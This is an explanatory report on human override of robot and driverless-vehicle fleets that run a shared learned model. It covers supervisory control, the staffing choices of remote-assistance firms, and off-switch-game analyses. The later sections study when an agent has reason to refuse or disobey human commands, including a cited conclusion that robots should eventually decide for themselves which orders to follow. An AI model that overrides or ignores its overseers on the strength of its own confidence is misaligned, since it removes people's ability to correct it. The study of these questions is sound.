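# Human expert override of learning agents that share one model, alongside automatic updates

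## What it means to override one agent when many share a model

Many robots, driverless cars and software assistants now run copies of a shared model. The company that runs them collects what each copy experiences, trains the model further on the pooled data and sends the updated model back to all of them. People still supervise these machines and can take control of one that gets into trouble. Engineers have studied that kind of intervention for decades in cockpits, power stations and chemical plants. Retraining a whole group of machines from shared experience is newer, and it complicates intervention because a correction meant for one machine can end up changing all of them, and an update can reach a machine while someone is steering it.

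### Supervisory control

The older practice is called supervisory control, in which a human sets goals, watches an automated system and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe it as starting, watching and adjusting processes that otherwise run by themselves. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, list such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, ships, aircraft, urban transit and robotic work on the deep ocean floor. They note that an operator's decisions in these jobs can have very serious consequences.

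Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, worked out the structure of supervisory control. His *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) describes a computer placed between the person and the process. The computer runs an inner loop, reading sensors and moving motors, while the person runs an outer loop, reading displays and giving instructions. When one person supervises several machines, Sheridan splits the computer into a part at the operator's desk and a part on each machine, connected by a slow or low-bandwidth link.

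The supervisor in this scheme has six jobs: to plan the work, teach the machine (give it its commands), monitor it, notice when it fails or finishes, intervene, and learn from the experience. There are five if detecting failure counts as part of monitoring. Sheridan, in *Automation*, calls teaching "programming" and lists diagnosis as a separate job. The idea of one person supervising many machines is also old. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history of the field from 1940 to the mid-1980s, describes it as the last of six stages of development and names warehousing among the new uses.

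Two of the supervisor's jobs, reprogramming the machines and learning from experience, change when the machines learn together. In 1984 Sheridan pictured the machines as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots", with the supervisor doing the reprogramming. In a learning fleet, a training run does much of this using pooled data, and the supervisor may not know what it changed. The supervisor and the model also now both learn from the same episode, and they may learn different things from it.

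### An invented fleet, and six terms

In an invented warehouse, 200 wheeled robots, each with an arm and a gripper, fetch bins from shelves and bring them to packing stations. All run version 12 of one model. Seven remote operators watch over them through cameras, and the company installs an update every Monday at noon. The robots form a fleet, which means all the agents that run the same model.

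| Term | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A deployed system that chooses and carries out actions by itself | One robot |
| Policy | The rule, here a trained model, that turns what an agent observes into its next action | Camera images in, wheel and gripper movements out |
| Shared model | One set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from which every agent in a fleet runs a copy | Version 12 |
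| Override | Any human command that takes precedence over what the agent would have done | An operator stops robot 57 |
| Update | A replacement of the shared model | Version 13 replaces version 12 on Monday |
| Mode | A state of the system that determines who is in control and what a given command will do | "Autonomous" or "operator driving" |

An operator can override a robot without steering it. An operator who orders robot 57 into another aisle has overridden it, but the policy still does the driving. The override is direct control only when the operator supplies the movements. Control passes from the robot to the human in a takeover and returns to the robot in a hand-back. An intervention is the record of the whole episode.

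### The fast loop and the slow loop

Suppose robot 57 stops in front of a strip of loose plastic film hanging from a pallet because its policy treats the film as a wall. It requests help. An operator looks through its camera, takes over, drives it past the film and hands back control. The episode lasts forty seconds and changes nothing in the other 199 robots. This is the fast loop, in which a human corrects one agent within seconds. The robot's own control cycle runs underneath this loop, too fast for a human to take part in. For example, the two-armed robots in *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) take 30 position commands a second.

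In the slow loop, all 200 robots send their records to a server, a training run adjusts the shared model, and every robot receives the result. The time this takes varies widely. The invented company takes a week and other organisations may take months, while Wang and colleagues sent a new policy to their 16 robots every 50 training steps during four-hour runs. The agents do not necessarily all update together. In the 96-robot fleet of *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), individual robots could be running different versions.

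A command in the fast loop affects one agent and normally ends when the operator hands back control, while a change in the slow loop affects every agent and lasts until the next version or a rollback to an earlier one. Different people usually work the two loops. The operator sees one robot on the screen in real time, with its film and its pallet, whereas the engineers who train the model mostly see counts and averages over the fleet. Problems start where the loops interact, which happens in four places.

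### Corrections become training data

While the operator drives robot 57 past the film, the robot records its camera images and the operator's movements. Wang and colleagues pool such recordings with data from the robots' autonomous work, and *SOP* (2026), a training system for robot fleets, also collects interventions whenever a human has control. Forty seconds of one operator's time may keep all 200 robots from stopping for the same reason.

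But the operator was thinking about only one robot. Perhaps she pushed through the film because she had just phoned the warehouse floor and knew nobody was standing behind it. The phone call isn't in the recording, so after Monday's update, 200 robots may push through hanging film without anyone having checked what is behind it.

Developers can keep expert corrections out of later updates to the shared model. *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses corrections to prepare the starting model, then trains it on the robots' own successful runs. People mark each run as a success or failure and reset the scene. Their judgements about one robot still affect the whole fleet through these labels.

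### An update changes what operators have learned to expect

Operators who work with a policy for some weeks learn where it fails and watch for errors there. Replacing it with a better policy can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions for some of these patients because she still trusts the software's predictions about them.

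Their measure of the problem is a compatibility score: of all the cases that the old model got right, the share that the new model also gets right. In symbols, with A(x, h) equal to 1 when model h gives the right answer on case x and 0 otherwise,

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁) · A(x, h₂) / Σ A(x, h₁).

Suppose version 12 of the warehouse model handles 950 of 1,000 test situations and version 13 handles 970, but version 13 fails on 30 of the original 950. The score is 920/950, or about 0.97, which looks harmless even though all 30 of version 13's failures are in situations that version 12 handled and the operators had stopped checking.

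Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with paid online workers, who sorted objects in a web game with advice from a program. Accepting good advice paid 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and working out the answer independently paid nothing. The advice was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted it would earn zero on average, and the only way to profit was to learn which objects the program got wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the program's accuracy to 85% for some workers. They did better if the update introduced no new kind of error, but if it did, they did worse than workers who received no update, because they had to learn again which objects the program got wrong.

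Ordinary retraining does little to prevent this. When the same researchers increased the training data for a simple classifier that predicts hospital deaths from 200 examples to 5,000, its predictions improved, but its compatibility score was 0.40. That is a far bigger jump in data than a weekly update would bring, so updates in a warehouse would probably cause less incompatibility. The game players were also accepting or refusing advice, which is easier than taking over a moving robot. The effect should still be in the same direction, because an operator also has to decide when to leave the machine alone.

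An operator may also mistake a new, correct action for a fault and interrupt it. Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013) warn of this in *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, which considers commanders of unmanned vehicles that learn, who must decide whether to trust behaviour they have never seen before. In their simulated patrols, learned tactics beat scripted ones when the pattern of threats changed, but the learned tactics were hard to interpret even in that small experiment. In a fleet that trains on interventions, a mistaken interruption enters the training data as though it were a correction.

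### An update arrives while a human is in control

At 11:59 on Monday an operator takes over robot 57, which is running version 12, and steers it towards a narrow gap that version 12 always crosses slowly. The update to version 13 installs at noon. At 12:01 she hands back control, and the robot crosses the gap at full speed. This is similar to mode confusion, in which an operator is wrong about which mode is active. Here the screen correctly showed "autonomous" and she knew the mode, but she thought the robot was still running version 12.

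How likely a robot's policy is to change between a takeover and the hand-back depends on when robots load new versions. In Wang and colleagues' system, each robot fetches the new policy after finishing an episode (one attempt at a task), so a takeover and hand-back within an episode involve a single version. *SOP* describes a cloud computer that streams updated policies to all robots on its own schedule, while the robots work and operators intervene.

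For a warehouse robot, the best solution is probably to delay the update until the operator hands back control. The fleet then runs two versions for a while, so somebody has to track which robot has which. *Learning from Fleet Experience* already attaches the policy version to every set of actions it sends to a robot. Delaying is a problem when the update repairs a dangerous fault, because the robot under the operator's control is the last to get the repair.

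### One fault appears in every agent at once

Copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, but staffing is usually based on the assumption that they fail independently. Suppose each of the 200 robots needs human help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, two need help at any moment, and more than seven need it only about 0.1% of the time, so seven operators helping one robot each are almost always enough. Now suppose version 13 misreads a new kind of reflective floor tape, which raises the share to 10%. The average rises to 20, and the seven operators are short-handed practically all the time, even though they work as fast as before and a person would not find any of the robots' situations difficult.

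But one good update to the shared model also fixes all 200 robots at once. Robots that share a model may not all share a fault, because their bodies differ. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that camera placement, fingertip wear and firmware can vary between robots that nominally run the same model, and that a better fleet average can hide a decline in robots with one revision of the gripper. In that case, the engineers in the slow loop would see an improvement while the operators answered more and more calls from the same thirty robots.

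### Bainbridge's ironies

All of this relies on a person who can still take over competently. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to undermine that person's ability to do so. Designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must then watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

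Manual skill fades with disuse, so a long spell of monitoring can turn an expert operator into a beginner. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an unpractised one overshoots back and forth. Knowledge of the process also fades, and it develops only through use. The operator also needs a sense of the current state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get the feel of the plant. Somebody who must take over in a hurry lacks that sense. Operators usually have to take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than average even though they are out of practice.

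Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. From all this, Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training. She draws on earlier studies and reports no experiment of her own, so her paper gives the direction of the effect but not its size. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the criticism to the usual remedies, including training and procedures, which they suspect worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

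A large fleet lessens the irony at first. An operator assigned to one robot that needs help once in 100 shifts would get almost no practice, but 200 such robots would produce about two calls a shift. Bainbridge acknowledges that where alarms are frequent, operators stay practised through their normal work.

Updates then reduce how much practice operators get. Suppose that under version 12 each of 200 robots needs help once a shift. That makes about 29 calls for each of the seven operators, most of them routine. If by version 30 each robot needs help only once in 50 shifts, there are four calls a shift, and at least three operators get none. Failure rates do fall sharply in practice. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training with 96 robots cut failures on one packaging task from 20.8% of attempts to 1.7%, which would leave an operator about a twelfth of the failures to practise on. The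 remaining calls are also likely to be harder, since training tends to remove common problems first, because they supply the most examples.

The warehouse also differs from the plants of 1983 because its process changes every Monday. Plant operators could forget how their process behaved, but what they remembered generally stayed true. A warehouse operator with a clear and confident memory of version 12 may do worse with version 20 than a newcomer who expects nothing in particular.

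Some of Bainbridge's old remedies still help. She recommends automatic shut-down wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and a warehouse robot, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop and wait. She also suggests letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift to keep their skills up. In a fleet that trains on interventions, someone must mark those periods as practice, a precaution her plants did not need. Otherwise, the next update will train the shared model on 200 robots' worth of unnecessary corrections.

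## Choosing what humans may command and whether the agent may refuse

How much an operator's faded skill matters depends on what the company lets operators command. An operator who is out of practice at driving a robot can usually still see whether somebody is standing in front of it, so faded skill matters less if operators only answer yes-or-no questions than if they steer. The company also has to decide what the agent does with a command that its own safety checks mark as dangerous.

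### Five forms of override

An operator can, in rising order of authority, stop the agent, veto an action it proposes, answer a question, suggest a path or take direct control. These place different demands on the connection, the operator's attention and the fallback state. An agent enters its fallback state, such as being stopped at the roadside, when neither it nor a human can safely continue.

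An operator who sees that something is wrong can stop a robot without knowing what it should do instead. She has to be watching, though, because a robot that fails to detect a problem will not alert her. If the camera picture takes a quarter of a second to reach her, she reacts in one second, and her command takes another quarter of a second to return, a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 3 metres before it starts to brake. Remote stops therefore suit trouble that develops slowly, such as a robot that keeps dropping bins, and the robot's own sensors have to prevent collisions. Standing still must also be safe, which is true in most warehouse aisles but not in a motorway lane. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US Senate inquiry that a truck whose request for help goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

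With a veto, the agent proposes an action and waits for the operator's decision. A delay of a few seconds is safe if the agent waits somewhere harmless. Remote staff at May Mobility, a driverless-transit company, approve or suggest driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, according to the company's letter to the inquiry. A veto suits an agent that can usually work out a good plan but cannot tell whether the plan is acceptable. The operator only has to pay attention briefly, but she has to judge a plan she did not make, and after many good proposals she may approve the next one out of habit. A company must also decide whether a proposal goes ahead if the operator does not respond. If it does, a broken connection has the same effect as approval.

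Even a short answer from the operator can have considerable influence on what the agent does. The agent sends a narrow question, the operator replies within seconds, and the agent uses the reply to choose its next action. This works over a slow connection and requires no driving skill, but the operator must understand the question exactly, and the agent must be able to wait safely. This form is right when the agent lacks one fact that a person can see.

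The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how such an exchange went wrong in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi approached a school bus in Austin, Texas, that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause.

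When an operator suggests a path, she chooses where the agent should go, but the agent still steers, brakes and watches for obstacles. She needs to understand the space around the vehicle, which takes more attention than answering yes or no. Moderate delay is tolerable because the agent can check the path against what its sensors detect as it drives. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The NTSB describes another use, after a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian and stopped in the traffic lane. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. A suggested path is a good choice when the agent can drive but cannot find a way through.

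Direct control makes the operator part of the steering loop, so every delay affects how the vehicle moves. Motional, another driverless-taxi developer, reported delays of 300 milliseconds from car to remote staff and 80 milliseconds in the other direction. Motional does not allow remote driving, but with these delays, even before adding the operator's reaction time, a car would travel about 1.7 metres between an event and the arrival of a command at 10 miles per hour, and nearly 6 metres at 35 miles per hour. The operator also has to watch constantly and needs manual skill, which Bainbridge found fades with disuse. If the connection breaks halfway through a turn, the agent has to stop the vehicle itself. These problems limit direct control to low speeds and short distances, in cases where the agent's own perception or planning has failed and leaving the vehicle where it is would be worse.

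### What seven driverless-vehicle firms chose

Senator Edward Markey began a Senate inquiry on 3 February 2026 by sending 14 questions to seven companies. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on the companies' letters and later correspondence. The companies set different limits for their remote staff.

| Firm | Most that remote staff may do | One-way delay | Where they work |
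|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Withheld | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | Withheld | Texas, California |
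| Waymo | Give advice, including paths; nudge a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad), medians | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Waymo and Tesla differ most clearly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff do not monitor particular cars. They respond to requests, and the car's driving system can use or reject what they send. Most exchanges take seconds, and Waymo told a senator that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. Only one of Waymo's tools comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to creep from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training.

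Tesla's remote operators can also give advice, change a car's path or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. If none of that works, they may drive the car remotely. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less, after the system has checked the connection and the car's condition, and the software then limits the speed to 10 miles per hour. Tesla argues that this lets a car in an awkward position move at once instead of waiting for a field worker or a first responder. That would help if the car were blocking an ambulance.

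Remote operators have hit large, stationary objects even within the low speed limit that was supposed to make remote driving safe. Electrek (2026) counted three crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla. In July 2025, a car would not go forward, and its safety monitor asked for support. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour, and a third crash followed in Houston. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the first two cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. The crash rate is unknown because Tesla has not published how often its operators drive.

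The companies released more about who does the work. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, roughly one for every 43. About half worked in the Philippines with local driving licences, while a US-based team handled collisions and other complex events. No other firm had staff abroad or a substantial share of staff without a US licence. Aurora required five years of driving history, and Tesla required three years with a licence. Training at Motional took about 60 days. Aurora's staff worked 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gave a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

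None of the seven would disclose how often remote staff intervene. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. That suggests its cars learned to get around such obstacles, but without the total number of interactions, the percentages don't show whether the cars need less help overall. Waymo and May Mobility treated details of crashes involving remote assistance as confidential. Tesla's letter, dated 26 March, left out the senator's question about such crashes, although two had already happened. According to Electrek, they became public only when Tesla removed the redactions from its crash reports in May.

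Markey's office treated the differences in delay as a safety problem in themselves. It cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a comparable figure for advice. For a stationary car waiting for an answer, the difference between 150 and 250 milliseconds probably matters little, since the assistant takes seconds to read the question. It would matter much more to a Tesla operator with a steering control, but Tesla is one of the two firms that gave no figure. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing legislation on delay, staff qualifications and reporting.

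The firms put great weight on the distinction between advising and driving. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the test is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. The school-bus case supports his main point, because one word from a remote assistant was enough to send the car past the bus. However, "drivers" overstates the role of someone who answers a question and cannot brake the car.

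### Leaving AI control in a data centre

Google took a different approach in 2018, when it let an algorithm control the cooling equipment in its data centres directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced the change. Two years earlier, Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had built the system to recommend settings for fans and other cooling equipment, and managers decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review (2018) credits that earlier arrangement with cutting the energy used for cooling by around 40%.

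Every five minutes, the new system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy possible actions would use, and chose those that would use the least while meeting its safety constraints. It also discarded low-confidence actions. According to Cooling Post, a local control system then checked each action before carrying it out. Operators could no longer veto individual settings, but they could leave AI control at any time. The plant would then switch to its on-site rules, according to Google, quoted by 9to5Google.

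When an operator took Google's cooling system out of AI control, an older automatic controller took over, so the operator did not have to run the cooling by hand or be in practice at doing so. Cooling also changes slowly enough to give people time to think. A driverless car in traffic has no equally simple controller that can continue the journey, although a warehouse robot could have a basic program that follows a marked lane to a parking spot. Unusually, Google's local controller could reject the AI's proposals, and operators could leave AI control without the AI's approval.

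### Obeying a dangerous command

All seven driverless-vehicle companies told the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. One reason to allow this is that remote staff see a slightly delayed picture and may be tired or looking at the wrong car. An agent that checks a path for obstacles at the last moment can catch some of their mistakes. Refusal also limits what an intruder can do with a stolen connection. An obstacle check should prevent crashes like the Tesla ones, but Tesla's letter does not list one among its conditions for remote driving, which include limits on speed and acceleration.

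The argument for absolute override is that humans need it most when the agent is wrong. If the policy that mistook hanging film for a wall can reject the operator's command, robot 57 will refuse to drive through the film for the same reason it called her. In a fleet, a faulty refusal also appears in every copy of the shared model at once. The operator must be able to predict what a command will do, and she can't if an update may change which commands the robot accepts.

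Aircraft makers differ on whether the computer may refuse a pilot's command. In normal operation, the computers on Airbus's modern airliners stop pilots from exceeding set limits on bank angle and on how sharply the aircraft can pull up. On Boeing's 777, the controls push back as the pilot approaches such limits, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed them. Airbus's design protects against a startled pilot who pulls too hard, while Boeing's allows for an emergency in which staying within a limit is more dangerous than exceeding it. In both designs, engineers set the limits in advance and pilots train with them. A learned policy that rejects any command it predicts will turn out badly gives the operator no such fixed limits. Even Airbus's limits depend on sound sensor data, and the computers drop some of them after certain failures.

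It is less clear that a right of refusal would have helped at the school bus. Markey's office wrote that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances, and asked whether the assistant had a US licence or had received outdated information. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's overseas staffing does not explain the error, and the NTSB has not reported the delay. The car sent the question because its software had not determined whether the signals were active, so it may have had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. An obstacle check might not have helped either, because a lane beside a school bus can be physically clear but illegal to use.

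One possible safeguard is to treat the two answers differently. The car could accept a "yes" immediately, because that answer would keep it stationary. A "no" would release the car, so the company could require a second person to agree, though this would cause some delay for the cars behind.

### How often overrides make results worse

No company in the inquiry published the share of interventions that left a vehicle worse off than its own choice would have. Experiments on human-AI teams offer indirect evidence. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 370 results comparing humans working with AI with humans or AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated system that adds new studies to this work as they appear, had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by its latest run.

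On average, combinations of humans and AI outperformed humans alone by 0.53 on Hedges' g, a scale that divides the difference in performance by how much performance varies. Where experimenters also tested the AI alone, the combinations did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 on the same scale (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

That does not mean that a third of overrides do harm, because a combination can fall short when the human rejects good advice or when she accepts bad advice, and the averages do not separate the two. Also, a robot that calls for help only when it is stuck shows remote operators the situations in which it performs worst, so human judgement should be more useful there than across all its work. Still, the evidence counts against assuming that a human's decision always improves on what the agent would have done.

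A fleet operator could measure this more directly by saving the action the agent would have taken before each takeover, then simulating both that action and the human's. May Mobility already simulates interactions that its staff could have handled better, but it uses the simulations for training. For rare events such as a person stepping out from behind a pallet, the result would depend heavily on how well the simulator represents people.

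### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows precisely how reliable a human must be, in a simplified setting, before an agent should defer to her. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to her.

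Suppose robot 57 considers pushing through the film. The action is worth +10 with probability 0.7, because the aisle behind is free, and −20 with probability 0.3, because a stack of glass jars stands there. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

A human who always knows the right answer would permit the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for her would be worth 7. Now let her make the wrong choice with probability e in either case. She permits the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

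0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

This exceeds 1 while e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the robot should ask her even if she is wrong almost half the time. Her decision is valuable because the robot's own choice is only slightly better than doing nothing, while a mistake carries a large penalty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever the action might be either good or bad. The result depends on the human's choice being linked to the action's real value. If she pressed the switch at random, like a lightning strike, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off. When the robot's estimate of the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

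Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π is the probability that the human permits an action of a given value, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises with value. P(C) is the probability that she reverses the choice the robot would have made. The gain rises with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad. It falls when she often reverses choices the robot has good reason to be confident about. For example, the researchers say it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding to preschool alone in a self-driving car.

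### The assumptions behind 0.46

Small changes to the film example move the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Waiting beats acting while e is below |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.46 |
| Each question costs 2 | 0.31 |
| Stopping costs 5 instead of 0 | 0.30 |
| The action is good with probability 0.95 | 0.095 |
| The action is good with probability 0.99 | 0.02 |

Seven operators share 200 robots in the fleet, so every request for help takes up time that another robot may need. The harm from stopping depends on the fallback state. A warehouse robot can wait beside a shelf with almost no harm, while a car halted in a fast lane may be in as much danger as one that keeps driving. If stopping were scored at −20, the same as the harmful action, waiting for a human would never be better than acting.

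The last two rows show why a confident agent has reason to refuse, and how much the outcome depends on whether its confidence is justified. Suppose the policy estimates a 0.99 chance of a good outcome when the true chance is 0.7, and the operator is wrong one time in ten. By the policy's estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and asking 8.9, so the robot pushes through the film. In reality, acting is worth 1 and asking 5.7. Retraining can introduce an error like this in all 200 robots overnight, whereas the operators' error rate is unlikely to change so abruptly.

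The calculation also treats the operator's two kinds of mistake as equally likely. If she never permitted a harmful action, waiting would still beat acting even if she stopped 85% of the good ones. If she approves everything, waiting yields exactly 1, the same as acting, and wastes time. *The Off-Switch Game* uses a more realistic pattern in which people make fewer errors when more is at stake. With one choice of settings, the operator wrongly stops the +10 action 27% of the time and wrongly permits the −20 action 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 4.4.

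The same arithmetic applies to requiring a second person to agree before the agent proceeds. With two operators who each err 10% of the time, independently, waiting is worth 5.6, compared with 5.7 for one operator, because two operators block more good actions. If the possible harm is −200 instead of −20, waiting is worth 0.3 with one operator and about 5.1 with two. A second opinion therefore makes sense for passing a school bus but not for nudging a bin. The benefit shrinks if both people rely on the same poor camera image, since they will tend to make the same mistake.

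Making the robot less certain of what the human wants would encourage it to ask, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. A robot has little reason to let an irrational human switch it off if it is very sure of what she wants, but it asks too often to be efficient if it is too unsure.

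### When each knows something the other does not

The film example gives the operator everything she needs to judge the action. In practice, she and the robot may have different information. She may have just phoned the warehouse floor, for example, while the robot has felt its gripper slip. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases the robot should sometimes act without asking, even if the human reasons perfectly.

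Their example is an assistant that deletes files for a user. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth −5 on version 1.0, which it crashes, and +5 on version 2.0. The user cannot see which code the assistant has. If the assistant always asks, her best rule is to permit the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, which she permits only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 1.75.

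If either party knows everything the other knows, that party can make the decision alone. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the operator more information or allowing a limited exchange of messages can mean that the agent should ask less often. More information or communication never reduces the best result the pair can achieve, but a company cannot assume that a better camera will give the agent more reason to defer. In a fleet, an agent's request should include whatever it knows that bears on the decision. For example, showing the proposed path with the slipping gripper marked is better than only asking "Proceed?" Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty and that the human makes no errors, so their example isolates the effect of missing information.

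*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can disobey any of a series of human orders. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the human values, then chooses the best action according to that estimate. If its model is right and the human sometimes errs, it does better than a robot that always obeys. This advantage depends on sometimes disobeying, and in the long run the robot obeys only the orders that are best for the human.

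In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked features the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had simply obeyed. Robots that tracked irrelevant features of the actions still did better than blindly obedient ones. A warehouse policy that scores speed and damage to bins, but not danger to people, may treat an order to wait at the film as a mistake because its model leaves out the operator's reason for giving it.

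Milli and colleagues propose a test of whether the robot's model is sound. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever it calculates, then fits its model to each order separately and checks whether that order is the best choice under the fitted model. With their estimation method, a sound model should nearly always pass. If it often fails, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should continue to obey. The test improved results in simulations where features were missing. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience for now. Their simulated human had fixed preferences and made simple random errors, so seven operators with different habits would be a harder test.

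In the warehouse, the case for obedience is strongest for stop commands, because a mistaken stop wastes a little time and a refused one may injure somebody. Robots should obey these commands without consulting the policy. A command to move is different, since refusing it leaves the robot parked. A separate obstacle check could reasonably block the move, but the operator needs a way to override that check, or robot 57 will never get through the film. She could confirm the command a second time and have the robot cross very slowly, much as a Boeing pilot has to pull harder to exceed a limit. The company should also keep these rules out of the weekly retraining, so that version 13 cannot change which orders 200 robots obey.

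## Deciding when to call a human and how many operators to have

A stop command works only if somebody is there to give it. With seven operators and 200 robots, nobody is watching most of the robots at any moment. The company therefore has to decide when to call an operator to a robot, and how many operators it needs to keep waits short.

### Watching robots or waiting for their calls

In human-gated takeover, a person watches the agent and decides when to step in. In agent-gated escalation, the agent requests help when a score passes a threshold. The score may measure how uncertain the policy is, how unfamiliar the situation is, or how likely the current attempt is to fail.

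A person who is watching can catch a mistake even when the robot is completely confident, but she can follow only a few robots, and her attention lapses. Escalation lets her do other work until a robot calls for help, but a robot that is confidently wrong never calls.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) compared the two approaches with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots trying to thread a ring over a peg. When people watched all three and chose when to intervene, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session. With ThriftyDAgger, an agent-gated method, they completed 9.2, even though people intervened less often (7.9 times against 10.6) and played a card-matching game between calls. SafeDAgger, an earlier agent-gated method, did worse than human watching. Its robots called for help 22.1 times and completed only 3.0 tasks. Letting the agent decide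 when to call is therefore an improvement only if it calls at the right moments. The study was small, but human watching would be much harder with 200 robots than with three.

### Setting the threshold

ThriftyDAgger requests help when either of two scores, novelty or risk, is too high. It measures novelty by training several policies on different samples of the same human demonstrations and comparing the actions they propose. If the policies disagree, the situation is probably unfamiliar. Risk is 1 minus the robot's estimated chance of finishing the task from its current position. Novelty alone would miss some situations where the robot needs help. For example, a robot may have seen a ring wedged against a peg many times and still be likely to fail there.

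The user sets the thresholds indirectly by choosing α, the share of time steps at which the robot should ask for help. Each threshold is the value that a fraction α of past scores exceeded. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 recorded novelty scores, for example, the threshold is the value that 100 of them exceeded. In the single-robot version of the ring task, novelty triggered a switch to human control on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%. Each rate was close to its 1% target, but together they came to nearly 2%, so a company that staffed for 1% would have had too few operators.

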